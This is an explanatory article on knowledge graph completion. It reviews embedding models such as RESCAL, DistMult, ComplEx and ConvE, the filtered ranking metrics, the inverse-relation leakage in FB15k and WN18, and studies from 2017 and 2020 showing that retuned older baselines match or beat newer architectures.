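# Tuned old baselines and new models in knowledge graph completion

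## What is knowledge graph completion, and how do the old and new models work?

Knowledge graph completion is the task of predicting facts that are missing from a database of facts. In *Knowledge Base Completion* (2017), Kadlec, Bajgar and Kleindienst retuned DistMult, a simple model from 2015, and beat almost every newer model on one of the field's standard benchmarks. In *You Can Teach an Old Dog New Tricks!* (2020), Ruffinelli, Broscheit and Gemulla tuned five models in a common setup and found that RESCAL, a model from 2011, rivalled or beat more recent ones.

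A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple of head entity, relation and tail entity, such as (Washington, capital_of, USA). Many papers say "knowledge base" instead of "knowledge graph", and "subject" and "object" instead of "head" and "tail". Most of the test data comes from Freebase, a large collection of general facts, and WordNet, a database of word senses and the links between them. Such graphs are missing many facts. Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, cite estimates that more than 66% of the person entries in Freebase and in DBpedia, a similar graph, lack a birthplace. Some missing facts are easy to infer from other facts, since a person's city of birth determines their country of birth. Others, such as nationality, can only be guessed, because a person born in Athens may not be Greek.

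The models discussed here make such guesses with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often a few hundred long, and a model learns one for every entity and every relation. A scoring function combines the three embeddings of a triple into one number, and a higher number means a more plausible fact. *On Evaluating Embedding Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (Wang, Ruffinelli and colleagues, 2018) explains that embeddings compress the graph, which forces the model to generalize beyond the triples in it. The scoring function, including any network layers inside it, is the model's architecture, and everything else that shapes the learned numbers is part of the training method.

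### The ranking test

To test a model, researchers hold back some true triples. They turn each test triple (h, r, t) into two questions, (h, r, ?) and (?, r, t), score every entity in the graph as a possible answer, and note the rank of the correct one.

But many questions have several correct answers. Suppose the test triple is (Marie Curie, won, Nobel Prize in Chemistry) and the training data already contain her prize in physics. A model that ranks physics first and chemistry second has made no mistake, yet the test answer gets rank 2. In *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, the 2013 paper that introduced the model TransE, Bordes, Usunier and colleagues therefore removed all other known true answers before ranking. Chemistry then moves to rank 1. These "filtered" ranks became the norm, but they correct only for facts in the dataset, so a true answer missing from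 it still counts against the model if it ranks above the test answer.

Two measures summarize the ranks. Mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, is the average of 1/rank over all questions, and Hits@K is the percentage of questions whose correct answer ranks among the top K. For three questions with ranks 1, 4 and 20:

MRR = (1/1 + 1/4 + 1/20) / 3 = 0.433

Hits@10 = 2/3 = 67%

The two can move apart. If the answer at rank 4 rises to rank 1, MRR jumps to 0.683 while Hits@10 stays at 67%.

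### Five scoring functions

RESCAL is the oldest of the five. Nickel, Tresp and Kriegel (2011), in *A Three-Way Model for Collective Learning on Multi-Relational Data*, gave each entity a vector of d numbers and each relation a square matrix R with d rows and d columns:

s(h, r, t) = hᵀ R t = Σᵢ Σⱼ hᵢ Rᵢⱼ tⱼ

The model multiplies every number in the head's vector by every number in the tail's, and R holds the weight for each product. An entity has the same vector in both positions, so training on facts where it is the head also helps when it appears as the tail. The matrices are large, with 10,000 numbers for each relation when d = 100.

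TransE needs only 100. It treats a relation as a step through space, from the head to somewhere near the tail:

s(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖

The bars stand for distance, so the score is 0 when the predicted point matches the tail exactly and negative otherwise. The design has trouble with relations that link one head to many tails, because training pulls all those tails towards the same point.

DistMult is a special case of RESCAL. Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, took the same formula and allowed the relation matrix to have non-zero entries only on its diagonal. (The usual date of 2015 is that of the conference version; ConvE, below, likewise appeared online in 2017 and at a conference in 2018.) With every off-diagonal Rᵢⱼ at zero, the double sum collapses to a single one:

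s(h, r, t) = hᵀ diag(r) t = Σᵢ hᵢ rᵢ tᵢ

That brings the cost per relation down to TransE's level, but it also makes every relation symmetric. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so swapping h and t changes nothing. Take h = (1, 2), r = (0.5, −1) and t = (2, 1):

forwards: (1 × 0.5 × 2) + (2 × −1 × 1) = −1

backwards: (2 × 0.5 × 1) + (1 × −1 × 2) = −1

If r stands for "is parent of", DistMult gives "A is parent of B" and "B is parent of A" the same score, whereas RESCAL can score them differently. For example, if RESCAL's matrix for r has (0, 1) as its first row and (0, 0) as its second, the score is the head's first number times the tail's second. With A = (1, 2) and B = (2, 1), "A is parent of B" scores 1 × 1 = 1 and "B is parent of A" scores 2 × 2 = 4. In the ranking test, DistMult's defect does little harm on FB15k, drawn from Freebase, where the questions that expose it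 are rare. It does clearly more harm on WN18, drawn from WordNet, where they are common.

Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016), in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction*, repaired the symmetry at small cost. Their model, ComplEx, keeps DistMult's sum but fills the embeddings with complex numbers, which have the form a + bi with i² = −1:

s(h, r, t) = Re( Σₖ rₖ hₖ conj(tₖ) )

In this formula, conj flips the sign of the imaginary part b, and Re keeps only the real part of the total. Because the formula conjugates the tail but not the head, swapping them can change the score. For example, the one-number embeddings h = 1, r = i and t = i give a score of 1, which becomes −1 when the head and tail are swapped. The swap leaves the score unchanged if the relation's embedding is purely real and reverses its sign if the embedding is purely imaginary, so the model can learn either kind of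 relation or a mixture.

ConvE is the only one of the five with several network layers. It reshapes the head's and the relation's embeddings into two small grids and stacks one on the other. Small filters, a technique from image recognition, then slide across the stack and pick up local patterns. Another layer compresses their output into a vector of the same length as an entity embedding. To get the score, ConvE multiplies this vector by the tail's embedding, position by position, and sums the results. Dettmers and colleagues argued that shallow models like DistMult can gain expressive power only through longer embeddings, which scale poorly to large graphs, whereas extra layers add power without lengthening the embeddings.

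### Losses, negative examples and other training choices

The embeddings start as random numbers. Training scores some triples, computes a loss that measures how bad the scores are, and uses an optimizer to adjust the embeddings to reduce that loss. *Bringing Light Into the Dark* (Ali, Berrendorf and colleagues, 2020) therefore describes a model as four components: the scoring function, the loss, the way of generating negative examples and the use of inverse relations.

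Negative examples are necessary because a knowledge graph contains only true triples. The usual remedy is to replace the head or tail of a true triple with another entity and treat the result as false. A margin loss compares the two:

loss = max(0, γ + s(negative) − s(true))

With a margin γ of 1 and a true triple that scores 3, a negative triple that scores 2.5 adds 0.5 to the loss. One that scores 1.5 adds nothing, so that pair does not contribute to the update of the model's parameters.

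Binary cross-entropy instead treats each triple as a separate yes-or-no question. It converts the score into a probability that the triple is true and penalizes confident errors heavily. For example, a score of 2 becomes a probability of 0.88, so the loss is 0.13 if the triple is true and 2.13 if it is a negative.

Cross-entropy makes all candidates for one question compete for a single unit of probability:

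loss = −log( exp(s(h, r, t)) / Σ exp(s(h, r, t′)) )

The sum runs over every candidate t′, including the correct t. If the correct answer scores 2 and the other two candidates score 1 and 0, its probability is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. Kadlec and colleagues considered this loss a good match for the filtered ranking test, where exactly one candidate is correct.

The number of negatives is a separate choice. Bordes and colleagues drew one for each true triple, and Yang and colleagues drew two. Other methods skip sampling and use all entities. *Canonical Tensor Decomposition for Knowledge Base Completion* (Lacroix, Usunier and Obozinski, 2018) compares each correct answer with every entity in the graph, including other correct ones. Dettmers and colleagues took a head and relation together, marked all their known tails as true and marked everything else as false. Scoring all tails at once cut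 an evaluation of a convolutional model on the benchmark FB15k from 3.34 hours to 35 seconds.

With reciprocal relations, each relation has a second embedding for its reverse. For every training triple (h, r, t), Lacroix and colleagues added (t, r⁻¹, h), and they answered the question (?, r, t) as (t, r⁻¹, ?). The model then predicts only tails, but it can give the same fact two different scores.

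Regularization keeps a model from fitting noise in the training data. The common L2 form adds a penalty proportional to the squares of the embedding values, while Lacroix and colleagues used cubes (L3). TransE rescales entity vectors to length 1, and ConvE uses dropout, which sets random values to zero during training. Embedding size, batch size (the number of examples per update) and learning rate (the size of each update) are also hyperparameters, which are settings researchers choose before training.

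### Four benchmarks

Bordes and colleagues built FB15k from Freebase and WN18 from WordNet. In both datasets, many test triples are reversed copies of training triples. Toutanova and Chen therefore cut FB15k to FB15k-237 in 2015, and Dettmers and colleagues later derived WN18RR from WN18.

| Benchmark | Training triples | Validation triples | Test triples | Relations | Entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
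| FB15k | 483,142 | 50,000 | 59,071 | 1,345 | 14,951 |
| WN18 | 141,442 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 18 | 40,943 |
| FB15k-237 | 272,115 | 17,535 | 20,466 | 237 | 14,505 |
| WN18RR | 86,835 | 3,034 | 3,134 | 11 | 40,559 |

Researchers choose hyperparameters on the validation triples and report results on the test triples. The figures for the two newer sets come from Ruffinelli and colleagues. Published counts differ slightly; for instance, Dettmers and colleagues count 40,943 entities in WN18RR.

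### New architectures came with new training methods

A higher score on one of these benchmarks shows that a whole system improved. It does not show which part of the system was responsible. Ruffinelli and colleagues set out the training methods of seven papers side by side:

| Paper | Model | Loss | Negative examples | Regularization | Optimizer | Reciprocal relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
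| Nickel and colleagues | RESCAL | Squared error | All possible triples | L2 | Alternating least squares | No |
| Bordes and colleagues | TransE | Margin | Sampled | Rescaling to length 1 | Gradient descent | No |
| Yang and colleagues | DistMult | Margin | Sampled | Weighted L2 | Adagrad | No |
| Trouillon and colleagues | ComplEx | Binary cross-entropy | Sampled | Weighted L2 | Adagrad | No |
| Kadlec and colleagues | DistMult | Cross-entropy | Sampled | Weighted L2* | Adam | No |
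| Dettmers and colleagues | ConvE | Binary cross-entropy | All entities | Dropout | Adam | Yes |
| Lacroix and colleagues | ComplEx | Cross-entropy | All entities | Weighted L3 | Adagrad | Yes |

*Kadlec and colleagues report that they fixed the L2 penalty at zero.

Each model in the table differs from the one above it in architecture and also in its loss, optimizer or regularizer, often in several of these three.

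When Yang and colleagues retrained TransE in their own code, its Hits@10 on FB15k was 53.9%, compared with the 47.1% that Bordes and colleagues had published. They attributed the difference mainly to the optimizer. DistMult reached 57.7%, which was 10.6 points above the published TransE score but 3.8 points above the retrained one. Practical limits could also weaken old baselines. Bordes and colleagues ran RESCAL without regularization because the regularized version did not scale.

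Copying baseline scores from earlier papers made comparisons even less reliable. Trouillon and colleagues retrained most of their baselines, but for lack of time they took the results for HolE, another 2016 model, from the paper that introduced it. On FB15k, ComplEx reached an MRR of 0.692 and HolE 0.524. Trouillon and colleagues attributed the gap partly to their different loss, and if anything they understated its effect. As Kadlec and colleagues note, Hayashi and Shimbo proved in 2017 that HolE and ComplEx are equivalent, so the gap cannot come from what the two scoring functions can express. The retrained DistMult was much closer to ComplEx, at 0.654. When Trouillon and colleagues drew 100 negatives per true triple, instead of the maximum of ten in their main experiments, ComplEx rose to 0.737, a larger gain than the one from DistMult to ComplEx.

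The paper that introduced ConvE had both problems. Its MRRs for DistMult and ComplEx on FB15k and WN18 are identical to those in the 2016 ComplEx paper. For their own runs of the two older models, Dettmers and colleagues describe a margin loss and embeddings of size 100, while ConvE had binary cross-entropy over all entities, dropout and embeddings of size 200. On FB15k-237, ConvE led DistMult by 50.1% to 41.9% in Hits@10. Removing dropout on the input embeddings lowered ConvE's score by 2.2 points, and removing all-entity scoring lowered it by 1.9. The DistMult baseline, as described, used neither technique. Neither depends on convolution, and Dettmers and colleagues remark that all-entity scoring would work with any model that scores triples one at a time.

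## What did retuning DistMult show in 2017?

Kadlec, Bajgar and Kleindienst of IBM Watson presented their study in August 2017 at a workshop of ACL, a large conference on computational linguistics. They kept DistMult's scoring function unchanged and looked for better training settings on FB15k and WN18.

### The search

In preliminary runs on FB15k they varied five settings. They then fixed the learning rate at 0.001 and the L2 penalty at zero, and concentrated on the other three:

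- embedding sizes of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024
- batch sizes from 16 to 2,048, doubling at each step
- 20, 50, 200, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 negatives per question

The loss was cross-entropy over the correct answer and the sampled negatives, and the optimizer was Adam. Adagrad usually needed far more iterations to do as well, and plain gradient descent never became competitive. Each run ended when Hits@10 on the validation triples stopped improving, which took about four hours on FB15k with a single graphics card.

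The best settings for FB15k were an embedding size of 512, a batch size of 2,048 and 2,000 negatives. For WN18, where the search covered far fewer combinations, they were 256, 1,024 and 1,000. The FB15k batch size and number of negatives were the largest values tried, so larger ones may work better. Raising the batch size from 16 to 2,048, with the other two settings at their best values, added 14.2 points of Hits@10. For comparison, ComplEx led DistMult on FB15k by 1.6 points in the paper that introduced ComplEx.

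### One architecture, four scores

By 2017 four teams had published FB15k results for DistMult, all with the same scoring function:

| Paper | Loss | Negatives per true triple | Optimizer | Hits@10 | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Margin | 2 | Adagrad | 57.7% | 0.35 |
| Toutanova and Chen | Cross-entropy | 200 | RProp | 79.7% | 0.555 |
| Trouillon and colleagues | Binary cross-entropy | Up to 10 | Adagrad | 82.4% | 0.654 |
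| Kadlec and colleagues | Cross-entropy | 2,000 | Adam | 89.3% | 0.798 |

Hits@10 rose by 31.6 points and MRR more than doubled. The last step added 0.144 to MRR, almost four times ComplEx's 0.038 lead over DistMult in the 2016 comparison.

The table doesn't show how much each change contributed to the gain, because each team changed several things at once. The second row comes from *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference*, in which Toutanova and Chen credited their improvement to longer embeddings (500 numbers instead of 100), the new loss with 200 negatives, and training on large batches. When they considered only entities of a suitable type as answers, DistMult's MRR was 0.352 at embedding size 10, 0.558 at size 100 and 0.631 at size 500. Going from 100 to 500 therefore raised MRR by about 0.07, compared with a total gain of about 0.2 over the original result,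 so embedding size probably accounts for less than half of the gain.

### Did DistMult beat 27 of 29 models?

Kadlec and colleagues wrote that DistMult could outperform 27 of 29 earlier models on Hits@10. Three of the 29 entries are the earlier DistMult results above, so 26 are for other models.

On FB15k the claim holds easily. A single DistMult model lost only to IRN, a neural network with a shared memory, which scored 92.7%. On WN18 the claim depends on an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several trained models. The ensemble scored 95.0% and lost to IRN and to R-GCN+, a graph network. The single model scored 94.6% and also lost to HolE (94.9%) and ComplEx (94.7%), so without the ensemble the count drops to 25. These margins are tiny, since a tenth of a point on WN18 is ten of its 10,000 test questions. Six of the 29 entries have no WN18 score.

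Hits@10 is also the measure that flatters DistMult most on WN18:

| Model | FB15k MRR | FB15k Hits@1 | WN18 MRR | WN18 Hits@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComplEx | 0.692 | 59.9% | 0.941 | 93.6% |
| NLFeat | 0.822 | not given | 0.940 | not given |
| DistMult, single | 0.798 | not given | 0.797 | not given |
| DistMult, ensemble | 0.837 | 79.7% | 0.790 | 78.4% |

On WN18, the single model's MRR of 0.797 is far below ComplEx's 0.941. It is also below the 0.83 that Yang and colleagues had reported for DistMult, perhaps because the new search was less extensive on WN18 and used Hits@10 to decide when to stop. On FB15k, the ensemble achieved the record MRR of 0.837. The single DistMult scored lower there than NLFeat, Toutanova and Chen's model without embeddings, which reached 0.822.

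A larger problem is that Kadlec and colleagues retuned only DistMult and copied its rivals' scores from the literature. Their table lists ComplEx at 0.692, although it had reached 0.737 with more negative samples. *Knowledge Graph Completion via Complex Tensor Factorization* (2017) reports that the other settings stayed fixed in that experiment, so adding negative samples alone closed more than 40% of the gap between the copied ComplEx score and that of the retuned single DistMult model.

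The study therefore shows that researchers had underrated DistMult, but not that the architectures are equally good. Kadlec and colleagues did not claim that they were. They called their work preliminary, suggested that more complex models might also gain a lot from tuning, and asked for a large comparative study.

### How can a model that ignores direction score so well?

DistMult gives every triple the same score as its reverse, which is wrong for most relations in these benchmarks. It does well partly because of inverse leakage.

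Freebase stored each fact as a pair of triples. James Ivory directed *A Room with a View*, so Freebase has one triple from the film to Ivory and another from Ivory to the film, under different relation names. Bordes and colleagues kept both kinds when they built FB15k and split the triples at random, so one half of a pair could end up in the training data and the other in the test data. WN18 has the same flaw. It contains both "Europe has part Estonia" and "Estonia is part of Europe".

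Toutanova and Chen found that 80.9% of test triples in FB15k and 94.0% in WN18 had two entities that another relation already linked in the training data. They counted links in either direction, so their figures include near-duplicate relations as well as reversed ones. Akrami, Saeef and colleagues (*Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, 2020) counted only reversals. For FB15k, they used Freebase's own record of which relations are reverses of each other and found a reversed copy in training for 41,529 of the 59,071 test triples (70.3%). For WN18, they found one for 4,658 of 5,000 (93%).

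DistMult can exploit these copies with very little effort. Suppose that "directed by" and its reverse, "directed", have the same relation vector r. Then:

s(film, directed by, Ivory) = Σᵢ filmᵢ rᵢ Ivoryᵢ = s(Ivory, directed, film)

DistMult's symmetry, a defect elsewhere, is useful here. If it learns the same vector for a relation and its reverse, it gives the test triple the same high score as the training triple. TransE has to learn a different vector, −r, for the reverse relation.

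A program with no embeddings can do the same. Dettmers and colleagues wrote a rule that finds pairs of reverse relations in the training data and answers test questions by flipping the known triples. Its MRR was 0.660 on FB15k and 0.963 on WN18, slightly above the 0.657 and 0.943 of their own model, ConvE. A similar rule by Akrami and colleagues put the right answer first for 71.6% of FB15k questions, compared with 73.8% for the best embedding model in their tests. NLFeat's 0.822 has the same origin. It learns a weight for each pair of relations that tend to link the same entities, plus weights for how often an entity appears in each position. The link weights alone gave an MRR of 0.779 on FB15k, but only 0.063 on FB15k-237, from which Toutanova and Chen had removed every test triple with such a link.

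WN18RR is less clean than FB15k-237. Dettmers and colleagues' rule still scores 0.35 on WN18RR, against 0.010 on FB15k-237, because WN18RR keeps relations that really are symmetric, such as the one between "question" and "inquire". Akrami and colleagues found that about a third of its test triples still have a reversed copy in training. DistMult's symmetry is correct for these relations.

It is harder to tell how much of DistMult's advantage over other models comes from leakage. Akrami and colleagues found that 86% of the FB15k test triples on which DistMult beat TransE, measured by MRR, had a reversed or duplicate copy in training. At least 70% of all test triples have such a copy, so the excess is modest. The change in results on FB15k-237, a harder benchmark, is better evidence. DistMult's MRR on FB15k was 0.423 in one implementation and 0.651 in another, both above TransE's 0.391, but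 on FB15k-237 TransE led by 0.288 to 0.238. Even this comparison is open to the objection Kadlec and colleagues had raised, because Akrami and colleagues used the software developers' settings and did not tune the models for each dataset. Kadlec and colleagues did not run FB15k-237, although it had existed since 2015.

### The question that the ranking test leaves out

Leakage explains how the right answer gets a high score. DistMult gives the reversed triple the same high score, but this lowers its results on FB15k only slightly. Wang and colleagues traced the small effect to the ranking test.

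Their example is the triple (Herbert Simon, nominated for, Nobel Prize). A DistMult model that scores it highly must score (Nobel Prize, nominated for, Herbert Simon) just as highly. Anyone using the model to fill in a knowledge graph would have to add both triples or neither, and would make an error either way. But the ranking test builds its questions from true triples. It includes "Simon was nominated for what?" and "Who was nominated for the Nobel Prize?", but no question with the prize as the nominee, so the test never ranks the false triple against a true one.

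DistMult's symmetric scoring is more likely to cause errors on WordNet, because WordNet's relations often link entities of the same sort in long chains. For example, a sunflower is a kind of flower, and a flower is a kind of plant. For the question "A flower is a kind of what?", DistMult gives "sunflower" the same score as the true triple "a sunflower is a kind of flower". "Sunflower" can then rank first, with the correct answer, "plant", second. If only a few wrong answers like this rank above the correct one, Hits@10 does not change, but Hits@1 and MRR fall. This matches DistMult's results on WN18, where the ensemble reaches 95.0% in Hits@10 but only 78.4% in Hits@1.

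Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter test, entity-pair ranking. For each relation, the model ranks every possible pair of entities, including nonsensical ones, after the removal of known training and validation triples. The score is the percentage of test triples that reach the top 100, with an adjustment for relations that have more than 100 of them. The two tests give very different pictures of the same architectures:

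| Model | FB15k, usual test (Hits@10) | FB15k, entity pairs (Hits@100) | WN18, usual test (Hits@10) | WN18, entity pairs (Hits@100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 84.5% | 10.4% | 93.7% | 9.7% |
| TransE | 77.7% | 36.3% | 90.8% | 31.5% |
| ComplEx | 83.3% | 45.2% | 94.8% | 87.7% |
| RESCAL | 68.7% | 30.3% | 93.9% | 60.9% |
| RuleN (rules, no embeddings) | 87.0% | 83.7% | 95.8% | 96.8% |

The second test has far more candidates, so the useful comparison is the order of the models within each column, since the scores are not directly comparable across columns. DistMult is ahead of ComplEx on FB15k in the usual test but last by a wide margin in the second.

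Results for single relations suggest that symmetry is the cause. One of WN18's five most common relations is symmetric, and all of DistMult's top 100 predictions for it were test triples. For the other four, which have a direction, DistMult found one test triple in total, while ComplEx found between 74 and 99 for each.

Wang and colleagues then discarded predictions with entities of the wrong type, such as a prize where a person belongs. DistMult's score on FB15k rose from 10.4% to 36.4%. About 90% of the relations in FB15k have different types for head and tail, so a type check removes most of the reversed triples. ComplEx's score also rose, from 45.2% to 61.9%, so embedding models rank other nonsensical triples highly too.

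Like the usual test, this one counts true facts as errors if the dataset lacks them. For the five common WN18 relations, Wang and colleagues checked how many of the supposed errors followed from known facts. Correcting for these helped TransE considerably but did not help DistMult. Their DistMult, which used six negatives per true triple and had an FB15k MRR of 0.660, was also weaker than IBM's. Better tuning might raise its entity-pair scores, but no setting can make the formula distinguish a triple from its reverse.

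### What happened when a rival got more negatives?

Kadlec and colleagues had wondered whether other models would gain from similar treatment. In *Knowledge Base Completion: Baseline Strikes Back (Again)*, Jain, Rathi and colleagues (2020) tried one part of this treatment on ComplEx, training it with every entity in the graph as a negative instead of a small sample. On FB15k, its MRR rose from 0.81 to 0.86 and its Hits@1 from 75% to 83%, while Hits@10 stayed at 91%. MRR also rose on the harder benchmarks, from 0.31 to 0.35 on FB15k-237 and from 0.42 to 0.47 on WN18RR.

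SimplE, a 2018 relative of ComplEx with separate embeddings for an entity as head and as tail, improved even more on FB15k, from 0.73 to 0.85. The gap between the two architectures shrank from 0.08 to 0.01. Jain and colleagues concluded that models trained this way become nearly indistinguishable on most datasets. Their conclusion fits FB15k and WN18 better than the harder datasets. On those, ComplEx with the cubic penalty and reciprocal relations of Lacroix and colleagues still led, at 0.37 on FB15k-237 and 0.49 on WN18RR. Both additions are part of the training method, so this lead is not evidence for a new architecture.

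Using all entities as negatives may be unnecessary. In a separate experiment on FB15k, Jain and colleagues varied the number of negatives from 100 to 14,000. ComplEx improved sharply at first and levelled off near 2,000, the top of the range Kadlec and colleagues had searched. In the earlier ComplEx experiment, performance peaked at 100 negatives and fell at 200. The loss may explain the difference. Under binary cross-entropy, many negatives can outweigh the single true triple, and the 2017 ComplEx paper suggests this kind of imbalance as the probable cause of the decline. Jain and colleagues used cross-entropy instead. The best number of negatives may depend on the loss, so a search that varies only one of the two can miss the best combination.

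The architecture also limits which training methods are practical. ComplEx and DistMult can score all entities with one matrix multiplication. In standard software, TransE's usual distance first requires a table with one difference for each combination of question, entity and embedding position. With 1,000 questions per batch, embeddings of size 2,000 and FB15k's 14,951 entities, the table holds about 30 billion numbers, or 120 gigabytes. A different distance formula avoids the table, but Jain and colleagues found that it generally made the models less accurate. For RotatE, a 2019 model that treats relations as rotations and has the same memory problem, they cut the embeddings to size 100 and processed each update in pieces. All-entity training then raised RotatE's MRR from 0.61 to 0.64 on FB15k and from 0.29 to 0.32 on FB15k-237, and left it at 0.45 on WN18RR.

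In the 2017 table, the single DistMult model's MRR on FB15k was 0.106 higher than ComplEx's. Jain and colleagues' ComplEx scores 0.062 higher than that same DistMult, but it uses embeddings of size 2,000 instead of 512, so this comparison is no fairer than the first. A fair comparison would give every model the same hyperparameter search, as Ruffinelli and colleagues set out to do in 2020.

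## What happened when five models were tuned in the same way in 2020?

Ruffinelli and colleagues at the University of Mannheim ran the same kind of hyperparameter search for RESCAL, TransE, DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE on FB15k-237 and WN18RR. They ran all five models in the same code and gave four of them the same number of trials. Kadlec and colleagues had earlier retuned one model and copied the scores of the models they compared it with.

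### The search

The search covered nearly every training choice in the literature. Negative examples could come from sampling, from comparing each true triple with every entity, or from the all-entity scheme in the ConvE paper. The loss could be margin, binary cross-entropy or cross-entropy. The margin loss was used only with sampled negatives, which left seven valid pairs of negative scheme and loss. The researchers trained TransE only on sampled negatives, with the margin loss or cross-entropy, so it had two pairs.

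For each pair they drew 30 combinations of the remaining settings, including:

- embedding sizes of 128, 256 and 512
- batch sizes from 128 to 1,024
- Adam or Adagrad, with learning rates from 0.0001 to 1
- an L1, L2 or L3 penalty or none, and various amounts of dropout
- reciprocal relations or none

The draws followed a quasi-random sequence, which spreads points over the possible values more evenly than ordinary random draws do. In total, each model had 210 combinations per benchmark, except TransE, which had 60. For comparison, the grid that Lacroix and colleagues used in 2018 had 28.

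Next, the researchers kept the best combination's categorical choices, such as the loss and the optimizer, and ran 20 more trials to refine numerical ones, such as the learning rate. They used Bayesian optimization, which picks new values based on earlier results. These trials rarely improved the test scores by much. Finally, the researchers trained each best configuration five times from scratch, kept the run with the best validation MRR and scored it on the test triples. The whole design comes to about 2,050 training runs, though many ended early.

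The group released its software as LibKGE. In *LibKGE*, Broscheit, Ruffinelli and colleagues (2020) explain that one configuration file defines each experiment, so a researcher can swap the scoring function and keep everything else the same. In *KGATE*, Loire, Brière and colleagues (2026) count LibKGE among several such libraries that are mostly unmaintained.

### Scores before and after

The table gives test MRR. For the five retuned models, "published" means each model's first reported score on that benchmark. For the three models from 2019, it means the best score in earlier papers, which Ruffinelli and colleagues quoted without rerunning the models. TuckER is a factorization model like RESCAL, and SACN uses a graph network.

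| Model | FB15k-237, published | FB15k-237, retuned | WN18RR, published | WN18RR, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESCAL | 0.270 | 0.357 | 0.420 | 0.467 |
| TransE | 0.294 | 0.313 | 0.226 | 0.228 |
| DistMult | 0.241 | 0.343 | 0.430 | 0.452 |
| ComplEx | 0.247 | 0.348 | 0.440 | 0.475 |
| ConvE | 0.325 | 0.339 | 0.430 | 0.442 |
| TuckER | 0.358 | – | 0.470 | – |
| RotatE | 0.338 | – | 0.476 | – |
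| SACN | 0.350 | – | 0.470 | – |

(In the study's online repository, Ruffinelli and colleagues list RESCAL's FB15k-237 score as 0.356.)

Every model improved, but by very different amounts. On FB15k-237, DistMult and ComplEx gained about 0.10, while ConvE gained only 0.014, the least of the five. Only ConvE's published score came from the team that designed the model. The scores for DistMult and ComplEx came from the ConvE paper, where they were baselines. This pattern fits the idea that researchers tune their own model harder than its rivals, although TransE, another baseline, also gained little.

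The models' ranking changed on both benchmarks. On FB15k-237, ConvE fell from first to fourth and RESCAL rose from third to first. On WN18RR, ComplEx stayed first and RESCAL rose from fourth to second.

Ruffinelli and colleagues also wrote that the differences between architectures "often shrunk". That holds on only one of the two benchmarks. Leaving out TransE, which had fewer trials and is far behind on WN18RR, the distance between the best and the worst model is:

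FB15k-237: 0.325 − 0.241 = 0.084 before, 0.357 − 0.339 = 0.018 after

WN18RR: 0.440 − 0.420 = 0.020 before, 0.475 − 0.442 = 0.033 after

With TransE included, the spread still falls on FB15k-237 (from 0.084 to 0.044) and grows on WN18RR (from 0.214 to 0.247). Weak tuning can exaggerate the differences between architectures, as on FB15k-237, or hide them, as on WN18RR, where four models looked almost equal before they were properly tuned.

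The newer models had almost no lead. In MRR, TuckER was 0.001 ahead of RESCAL on FB15k-237, and RotatE was 0.001 ahead of ComplEx on WN18RR. Leads this small are not meaningful, because retraining a winning configuration five times produced standard deviations of up to 0.003. RotatE had a clearer lead over ComplEx in Hits@10 on WN18RR (57.1% against 54.7%), but Ruffinelli and colleagues had selected their models by MRR.

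TransE's MRR on WN18RR is about half that of the next lowest model, yet its Hits@10 of 52.0% is slightly above RESCAL's 51.7%. According to the LibKGE project page, TransE ranks the right answer first for only 5.3% of the questions, compared with 43.9% for RESCAL, but ranks it in the top three for 36.8%. The scoring function probably explains this. If a relation is symmetric, h + r must lie near t and t + r must lie near h, which forces r towards zero. The predicted point, h + r, then lies next to h, so the entity in the question outranks the correct answer. WN18RR has many symmetric relations, and changing the loss or optimizer does not alter this geometry.

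### Which settings mattered?

The best combination of settings for each of the five models used cross-entropy loss on both benchmarks. Ruffinelli and colleagues found this surprising, because cross-entropy assumes one right answer and many questions have several. Almost no other setting was consistent. For example, ComplEx did best on FB15k-237 with sampled negatives, embeddings of size 256, an L3 penalty and reciprocal relations. On WN18RR it did best with all entities as negatives, embeddings of size 128, an L2 penalty and no reciprocal relations.

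To estimate roughly how much each setting in a winning combination mattered, Ruffinelli and colleagues looked up the best validation MRR among all combinations with a different value for that setting. The table shows the drop in MRR for the loss function, next to the largest drop for any of seven other settings, such as batch size, optimizer and reciprocal relations.

| Model | FB15k-237, without cross-entropy | FB15k-237, largest other drop | WN18RR, without cross-entropy | WN18RR, largest other drop |
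|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESCAL | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| TransE | 0.071 | 0.095 | 0.051 | 0.059 |
| DistMult | 0.031 | 0.003 | 0.024 | 0.015 |
| ComplEx | 0.038 | 0.005 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| ConvE | 0.004 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

The choice of loss mattered for DistMult and ComplEx but hardly at all for ConvE, which helps to explain the older rankings. Without cross-entropy, the best validation MRR on FB15k-237 was 0.339 for ConvE, 0.319 for DistMult and 0.315 for ComplEx, so ConvE beat both, as it did in the paper that introduced it. When cross-entropy was allowed, both overtook it. ConvE's median combination of settings also scored higher on this benchmark than any other model's, so a comparison with older losses and little tuning would favour it.

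The table compares the winner with other combinations, which may differ from it in many ways. Ruffinelli and colleagues therefore warned that the drops are not the effects of single settings. To measure the effect of reciprocal relations, one would train the same combination with and without them. For RESCAL on WN18RR, the drop is 0.010 for each of embedding size, batch size, type of negatives, starting values and reciprocal relations, most likely because one runner-up differed from the winner in all five. The winner had also been through the Bayesian trials. *Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Ruffinelli, 2023), a doctoral thesis that extends the study, attributes some of the larger gaps partly to this extra tuning.

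Lacroix and colleagues had come closer to measuring the effect of a single component, because they ran the same grid with and without reciprocal relations. The effect was largest for CP, a decomposition from 1927 that gives every entity one embedding as head and an unrelated one as tail. Reciprocal relations raised CP's MRR from 0.20 to 0.95 on WN18 and from 0.12 to 0.47 on WN18RR. They raised the MRR of ComplEx, which uses the same embedding in both positions, by only 0.01 on WN18RR and 0.02 on FB15k-237. A plausible reason is that CP learns nothing about an entity as a tail from triples where it is the head, and the reversed triples put every entity in both positions. Lacroix and colleagues said they had no strong theoretical explanation for such large differences.

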